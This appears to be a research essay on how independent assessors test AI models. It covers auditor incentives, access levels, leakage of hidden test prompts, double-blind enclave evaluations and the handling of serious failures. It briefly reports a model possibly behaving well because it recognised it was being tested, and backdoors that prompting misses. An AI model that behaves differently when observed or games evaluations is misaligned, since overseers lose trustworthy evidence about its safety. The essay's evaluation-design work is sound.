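The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can have three functions. Assessors can confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design or examining whether the results support the conclusions. They can assess robustness using their own methods, which may include attacking the safeguards. They can also supplement the developer's team with expertise or staff.

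Rerunning a developer's tests can show that the developer reported them accurately, but it may miss failures that those tests don't cover. If the developer never tested long conversations, the rerun won't show how the model behaves in them. Outside specialists who supplement the developer's own testing aren't really a check on the developer, even when they come from an independent university. A statement that "outside experts took part" is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also says what they did.

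Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They don't consider an internal audit department independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. The Forum, by contrast, accepts that a developer's own staff can carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that run the developer's internal assessments.

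A developer that controls which reports are published can undo the benefit of a good test. Suppose each assessor finds harm in 90 per cent of unsafe models. If the developer hires one assessor and has to publish the report, an unsafe model gets a clean report, one that finds no harm, 10 per cent of the time. If it hires three who work separately and can choose which report to publish, it will have at least one clean report for an unsafe model 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³).

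Developers can sometimes control who learns what an outside tester found. When Scale AI became an outside evaluator for the US government's AI safety institute, it said developers could test with it and "choose whether to share the results" with the institute. This may encourage more developers to take part, but the government can't assume that the results it receives are typical. Brundage and colleagues also note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, so readers can't ask them what they found.

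Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report might explain how to get past a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publish a version without the sensitive details. Under their proposal, the developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried part of this by reading the full version of a developer's safety document and then saying publicly whether the omissions in the published version were reasonable. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it.

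### When the tester also sells repairs

A tester who hopes to sell a fix has a reason to exaggerate the problem and, after the sale, a reason to conclude that the fix worked.

The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Andersen audited some work that it had helped to design. Brundage and colleagues therefore want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting.

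Recommending repairs is less of a problem than selling them. Penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, usually recommend fixes and often test again afterwards, but they can do this without earning anything from the fixes. A newer plan from MLCommons (2026), a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, is harder to classify. It would offer developers practice tests to guide their training and official tests to verify the results. MLCommons wouldn't be selling repairs, but it would be helping developers improve on the kind of test it certifies.

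### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements affect what auditors report comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the trial made four changes:

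- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

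Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the plants with the highest readings accounted for most of the reduction.

The trial made several changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The higher fee may have mattered as much as its source, since an auditor paid too little to take proper measurements has a reason to invent them. An AI developer that paid testers through a central fund but still chose them itself couldn't count on the same results.

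The trial is strong evidence that who hires professional auditors can affect how honestly they report. This probably applies to AI too, especially to reports that find no problems. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, because the tasks differ. The auditors in Gujarat measured a known pollutant at a known place, and a second engineer could repeat the measurement. An AI red team has to search for failures nobody has seen before. If a second team finds a failure that the first one missed, the first team may have been dishonest, unlucky or less skilled.

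Random assignment would also be harder because some testing organisations are small and specialised. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research has about 15 to 20. Apollo specialises in tests for deception, but a random draw could send it to test for biological risks. Regulators could instead draw at random from the few teams qualified for each risk. To check the testers' work, they could have a second team test a sample of the same models, or include a model with a known weakness and see which testers report it.

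Finally, the plants faced a regulator that could penalise them for a bad report. An AI developer that takes part voluntarily may face no penalty, and can stop inviting a tester whose reports it dislikes.

### Pressure from the client, and borrowed ideas

Interviews with red teamers suggest that outside testers come under similar pressure. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One, who worked for an outside firm, recalled that his boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the red team should let the defenders win, to "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". Another outsourced tester's team found a serious weakness in a weather-prediction system. The defenders had no means to repair the weakness, and managers ordered the team to stop its attacks.

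The timing of the tests partly explains the pressure. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a fault in the basic design is expensive to fix and may delay the product.

Clients and managers also narrowed the tests. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. A chatbot could pass that test and still give dangerous advice in ordinary words. Another interviewee thought internal testers became less creative because they knew how their colleagues had trained the model and looked for the faults they expected that training to cause.

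The 17 people interviewed were describing their own work, and more than half had under a year of red-teaming experience. Ren and colleagues didn't compare what different teams found. The interviews therefore show how a tester who works for another company can come under pressure, but not how often that pressure changes a report.

Testers who are free of this pressure can still share the same blind spots. Of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 15 were PhD students and only three came from industry. Twelve had created red-team datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Those who reused a dataset often adopted its definitions of harm. Nineteen studied only single prompts and replies, although some recognised that longer conversations could expose failures that single prompts miss. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming language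 models with experts from other fields.

Some testers questioned the prompts and labels they reused. One removed 100 prompts about copyright from a widely used dataset because he disagreed with their labels. But when two outside teams use the same prompts and the same definition of harm, a second report that finds no problems adds little to the first, even if neither team has any connection with the developer.

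### What an outsider can find in a week

Insiders may well be better at finding failures. They know how the company built the model, can examine its internal workings and may have months to test it. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors usually have far less computing power and fewer staff than the developer's own teams, and rarely get more than a few weeks. Some have had to start again because the developer updated the model during the test.

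Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts, read the model's reasoning, switch filters off and test versions without safety training | Topics in the training data, main safeguards and how well they work, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
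| 2 | Fine-tune the model, see the probabilities of its words and the filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in the released product | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Examine and change the model's internal activity, inspect the filters directly | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues believe that level 1 is the minimum under the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. The code does describe 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had only about a week. AEF-1 calls for enough technical access to assess the feature being tested, and for relevant information such as earlier internal results and known weaknesses.

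A simple calculation shows how much time can matter. Suppose a team with good access needs ten working days on average to find a serious failure, and its chance of success is the same on each day until then. Its chance of finding the failure within t days is

1 − e^(−t/10)

which is 39 per cent for five days and 86 per cent for 20. An inside team that has 20 days but reports only half of what it finds would report the failure 43 per cent of the time. An outside team that reports everything but has only five days would report it 39 per cent of the time. With 20 days, the outside team would do about twice as well as either.

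More of one kind of access can't always make up for too little of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester who can only send prompts may miss a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), even with full details of the training data. Researchers who examined or altered the internal activity of openly available models have found harmful behaviour that prompts alone had missed. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had apparently not tried these methods on leading closed models, so their value there is less certain.

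The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, because a leak could help competitors or attackers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors eventually to have access comparable to that of trusted engineers inside the company. Both positions are reasonable, and secure technical access could reduce the conflict between them. But if the developer alone decides what information is necessary, it also determines which failures the assessor is likely to find. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

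Access also makes testers dependent on the developer. As long as developers grant it voluntarily, an outsider who wants to test the next model has to stay on good terms with them, so the testers with the deepest access may have the most to lose from an unwelcome report. This is a strong argument for giving assessors a right to access that doesn't depend on their findings.

### Comparing insiders with outsiders

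Few public comparisons of internal and external tests on the same AI model exist, and they are hard to interpret. In the clearest case so far, UK AISI and OpenAI got different results on GPT-5.6, but the difference may reflect the testers' skill or methods as much as their independence.

Sometimes the disagreement is over what a result means. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low rates of deception in tests, but Apollo Research was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised it was being tested. In another case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. That is useful to know, but the public can't tell from it how closely the two sets of results agreed.

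OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models. A competitor has a commercial reason to find failures, which may offset the usual pressure to report none. But each company knows that the other will be reporting on its models too, so both may soften their criticism.

A better experiment would give the same model to several inside and outside teams of similar skill. Half of each group would get full access for 20 days, and the other half would get prompt-only access for five days. The organisers would first put known weaknesses into the model, then record which ones each team found and which it reported. Comparing the two halves would show how much access and time affect what testers find, and comparing what each team found with what it reported would show whether insiders leave out more than outsiders do.

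## Can one testing programme serve both uses?

One programme can serve both uses if the developer counts each failure before training on it and withholds some tests from the training team. But the people who repair the model want to know exactly what went wrong, and the more they learn, the less useful the same test is for assessing the model again.

### Google's two kinds of evaluation

Google DeepMind has run two kinds of safety test since the first Gemini models in 2023. According to Weidinger and colleagues, the training team can run development evaluations regularly to track how successive versions of a model are doing. People outside the development team run assurance evaluations to inform the release decision, using prompts the development team can't see. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, then reviews the results. Its members met before the first Gemini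 release to learn how to interpret the results.

In 2023 Google gave the training team only high-level insights from the assurance evaluations, to help it fix problems. Google did the same for Gemini 2.5 in 2025, and also gave the findings to product teams so that they could add filters.

Over the same period, Google increasingly automated the red teaming that supplies training data. For Gemini 2.5, its automated attackers could produce thousands of useful examples an hour. Human red teaming now looks more like assessment. According to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a public summary of the model and its tests, specialists in the company's Trust & Safety organisation do this work and pass only high-level findings to the model team.

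This arrangement prevents the model being tested from simply memorising the test prompts, but the two sets of prompts are still not independent. In 2023 a language model wrote Google's text prompts, starting from examples people had collected. Google filtered and rewrote them, then divided them between development and assurance. The model being tested could therefore do well on the assurance prompts partly by learning patterns that the language model produced in both sets. Google has since kept updating its assurance prompts, which should help but makes it hard to compare one family of models with the next.

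Outsiders get precise figures only from the less independent tests. The Gemini 3.6 Flash card reports that violations on automated development tests fell by 1.35 percentage points in text conversations and by 5.45 points across languages, compared with Gemini 3.5 Flash. It gives no figures for the human red teaming, stating only that the model met the launch thresholds for child safety, matched or outperformed its predecessor on content safety, and raised "no egregious concerns". Google could publish an overall failure rate without revealing any prompts. In April 2025 the public had even less information. Google said it had run assurance evaluations before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a week after that statement it had still not published a model card (Fortune, 2025).

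### How much a high-level finding gives away

Google said its first Gemini models had particular room for improvement on medical advice and harassment. A training team told this can collect more medical examples without seeing any test prompts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude needed only a summary of the worrying behaviour to generate training data that sharply reduced failures on the original test.

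The worst-case damage from such findings can be calculated. Suppose the assurance team has N prompts, drawn at random from the attacks that matter, and each finding has m possible outcomes (two for a simple pass or fail). After t findings, there are at most m^t possible sequences of outcomes, so a training team that responds to each sequence in a fixed way can end up with at most m^t different models.

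For a model that someone chose without any information from the test, the chance that the test understates its failure rate by ε or more is at most e^(−2Nε²). (This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics.) The chance that the test does this for at least one of the m^t models is at most m^t times as large. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

ε = √((t × ln m + 3) / (2N))

where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. With 1,000 prompts and ten findings, the limits are:

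| What the training team learns each time | Possible outcomes (m) | Largest likely understatement (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 1 | 3.9 |
| Pass or fail overall | 2 | 7.0 |
| Exact number of failures | 1,001 | 19.0 |
| Pass or fail on each of 20 kinds of harm | 1,048,576 | 26.6 |

If the team saw the result for every prompt, the formula would give no useful limit on the error. Real teams don't exploit a test as thoroughly as the formula allows, so the actual error is probably much smaller than the limit. The table is more useful as a guide to what to disclose. A list of failed categories helps the training team far more than a pass or fail, but it also reveals much more about the test, including more than the exact overall score would. An assurance team could usually give only the overall verdict and name categories only when a model does badly.

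The formula assumes that the test covers everything that matters. Suppose users encounter 20 kinds of harm equally often, the model fails on each 10 per cent of the time, and the test covers only ten of them. Even if the prompts stay secret, the training team can hear which kinds failed and reduce those ten failure rates to 2 per cent. The test then correctly shows 2 per cent for the kinds it covers, but users still face an overall failure rate of 6 per cent.

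### Splitting the findings, or searching again

A developer without a separate assurance team can divide its red team's findings before anyone trains on them. The company with 40 harmful conversations could train on 20 and hold back 20 for assessment. Someone outside the training team should make the split, preferably by tester or attack method, so that near-copies end up in the same half.

Twenty withheld conversations make a very small test. If the retrained model still fails on 10 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate on similar attacks runs from 27 to 73 per cent. Even if it fails on none, the upper limit is 14 per cent. Splitting therefore works better for large automated collections than for a few conversations that people found by hand.

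Once the developer has measured the repair, it can train on the other 20 too. Every conversation then serves both uses, but the developer has no unused findings left for assessing the final model.

A testing programme can serve both uses better by running a fresh campaign with new testers after each repair. The new attacks can't leak into the training data for that repair because testers write them afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues used human testers who adapted to Gemini's replies, partly because fixed public tests can end up in training data.

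New testers are less likely to repeat ideas that the model has already trained on, but they may be better or worse attackers than the old ones. To make the comparison fair, the company can have them attack both the old and new versions without telling them which is which. Suppose the true success rate has fallen from 4 to 2 per cent. With 1,000 independent attempts on each version, the company has about a three in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. But this requires 2,000 attempts after every repair, twice as many as in the original campaign.

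A developer also has to decide when to stop repairing the model. If it trains the model on the findings of the last campaign and then releases it, nobody has assessed the version that users get. It could instead release the version that the testers attacked, with its remaining faults, or pay for another campaign. A small final campaign may be a reasonable compromise when the last repair was minor.

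### Test prompts held by an outside body

An outside organisation can keep test prompts secret from everyone at the developer, including its assurance team. MLCommons does this with AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard. It has practice prompts for developers and a separate hidden set for the official test. Developers can work on the practice prompts without using up the hidden ones, though the practice prompts also reveal the style of the test.

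MLCommons warns that a good score on its benchmark doesn't show that a model is safe. The prompts aren't what real users would send, because experts wrote them to be clear and easy to assess. Scores also vary considerably with the choice of prompts and the automatic grader's mistakes.

Hidden prompts may not stay hidden once an evaluator uses them. A company's private model normally runs on the company's own computers, which receive each prompt in readable form. The company can promise not to keep the prompts, but the evaluator can't easily check. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), this is why the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one.

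Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs information that the other has good reason to protect. The evaluator wants access to the model, which the developer doesn't want to give. The developer wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to agreed limits, but watching the evaluator may reveal the test.

They compare the risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen knew the official US test procedure in detail and wrote software that recognised the test and turned on the full pollution controls only while it was running. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

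Secrecy can also make a test worse. After one outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of that help by giving evaluators better access and more information about the model. The evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would keep their independence. This approach seems right for a final assessment, but for repair work, close cooperation like UK AISI's weekly meetings with OpenAI is probably worth the loss of secrecy.

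### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to run outside prompts on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI, an auditing organisation, used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the pilot's software, neither evaluator could see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies (*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

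The tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Outsiders can use the signature to check that the chip is genuine, and the fingerprint to check that it is running the software they agreed on.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out seven steps:

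1. The developer prepares its model and code, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model or prompts to practise with.
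5. Each side uploads its real material and can black out secret parts of its code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. The software confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. When both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both of them, as they have agreed.

The sixth step is necessary because the code can be as secret as the model. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on secret code being made up of elementary operations that aren't secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. If none of the permitted operations can send data out, the evaluator doesn't need to know how the developer has combined them.

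The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the enclave's software to confirm its fingerprint, and the evaluators relied on Google's own services to verify the signature.

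The security of an enclave depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together to break it. The cloud company usually has little reason to try, but here it was Google, which also owned the model. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, but the evaluators had to trust it more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would be an obvious improvement.

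Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. Other designs can be much more expensive. A prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) cost 2.2 times as much as running the same tests on an ordinary processor, and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics processor, the usual hardware for AI. Trask and colleagues' pilot needed only one graphics processor, while the largest models need many. They report no scores, so the pilot provides evidence about the method but does not show how safe Gemini is.

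The method could be very valuable for fixed prompts, because an evaluator could reuse them on the next model and be fairly confident that any improvement didn't come from training on them. But the enclave can't prevent a developer from testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the top scorer. Evaluators could guard against this by limiting the number of tests and withholding the results until the developer has chosen a version.

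The method is less suited to adaptive attack. A human red teamer reads each reply before writing the next prompt, so the two sides can't review the whole test in advance. They could allow a live conversation through the enclave, but then the developer couldn't watch for misuse. An automated attacker could run inside the enclave, but it would need its own computing power, and the developer would have to approve a program whose attacks it couldn't see. Secrecy also matters less for adaptive attack, since a good attacker can write new prompts for the next model.

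### Separate tests for weapons

US law separates the two uses when the military buys weapons. In developmental testing, the contractor and the office managing the purchase look for faults and fix them. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic combat conditions to find out whether it works well enough. Congress created the post of director to oversee operational testing in 1983. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the procurement officials. A major programme can't move to full production until it has completed its initial operational tests, and with few exceptions the contractor's employees can't help run them.

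This system protects the judgement mainly by having different people make it, and much less by keeping the test secret. The contractor can learn in detail why its weapon failed. Its engineers could tune the weapon to the conditions on the test range, but repeating the trial is still a reasonable check on most of their work, as it is for repairs to a computer network. An AI developer can train its model on what it learns from a test, so an AI assessor needs to keep the test secret as well as be independent.

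AI companies could more easily copy the rule that production must wait. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council has a similar role, but it is part of the company that wants to release the model. Operational testers also use weapons that closely resemble the ones the factory will produce, whereas an AI developer may keep changing its model after the final test. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes research into verifiable inference, which would let an auditor or user check that a running model is the one outsiders evaluated.

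The separation is expensive, so the Department of Defense encourages the two groups of testers to plan together and share data. AI assessors can also safely learn from a developer's own tests. Sharing does damage only when the training team learns about the assessors' secret prompts.

### When the assessor finds something serious

Suppose an assessor tests a chatbot on 1,000 secret prompts, and the chatbot answers one of them with medical advice that could kill somebody. If the assessor gives that prompt to the developer, the developer can fix the problem, but the prompt is no longer a fair test. Keeping it secret preserves the test but leaves the chatbot dangerous.

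Before release, the assessor can often avoid the choice by telling the executive that the chatbot has failed but withholding the prompt. No user is in danger as long as she delays the release. The delay will be longer, though, because the training team has to look for the fault without an example.

The case for reporting is much stronger after release, because the harm from continued dangerous advice outweighs the benefit of keeping one prompt out of 1,000 valid. If the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and gives the dangerous advice in one in a million, it does so ten times a day, or about 300 times in a month.

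Reporting every failure, however, can make the rest of the test useless for checking the repair. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 prompts fail and the assessor reports all 30. The chatbot has already passed the other 970, so it will probably do well on them again whether or not the repair worked. If the assessor replaces only the 30, an unchanged chatbot would fail on about one of the replacements, and its measured failure rate would drop from 3 to about 0.1 per cent. The assessor therefore has to replace all 1,000 prompts with new ones chosen in the same way.

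Alternatively, the assessor can divide the 1,000 prompts at random before the test and report failures from only one half. The other half should contain about 15 failures and still gives a fair estimate of the failure rate before and after the repair. Some of those 15 may also be serious, so the assessor could report any that exceed a set severity and use the remaining prompts to judge only the less serious failures.

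An assessor can also describe the failure without handing over the prompt. The developer then has to repair the general problem, and the assessor can use the secret prompt and variations on it to check whether the repair worked. But the developer may misunderstand the description, and users are at risk until the repair works. Handing over the prompt if it still works after a few days would limit the harm.

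When even a few days is too long, the developer can use the prompt immediately, but only to block the danger by adding a filter or switching off a feature. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the prompt can still test the model with the filter off. It is no longer a fair test of the filter, which may also block harmless questions if it was made in haste.

This works only if the prompt never gets into later training data. Developers have accidentally trained on properties they meant to keep for testing, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes (the CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning). An assessor should therefore assume that any prompt it has given a developer is no longer a valid test.

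The main long-term burden of reporting serious failures is writing new prompts. An organisation with 12,000 unused prompts that retires 1,000 after each test can run 12 tests. If it tests one model a month, it has a year to write the next 12,000.
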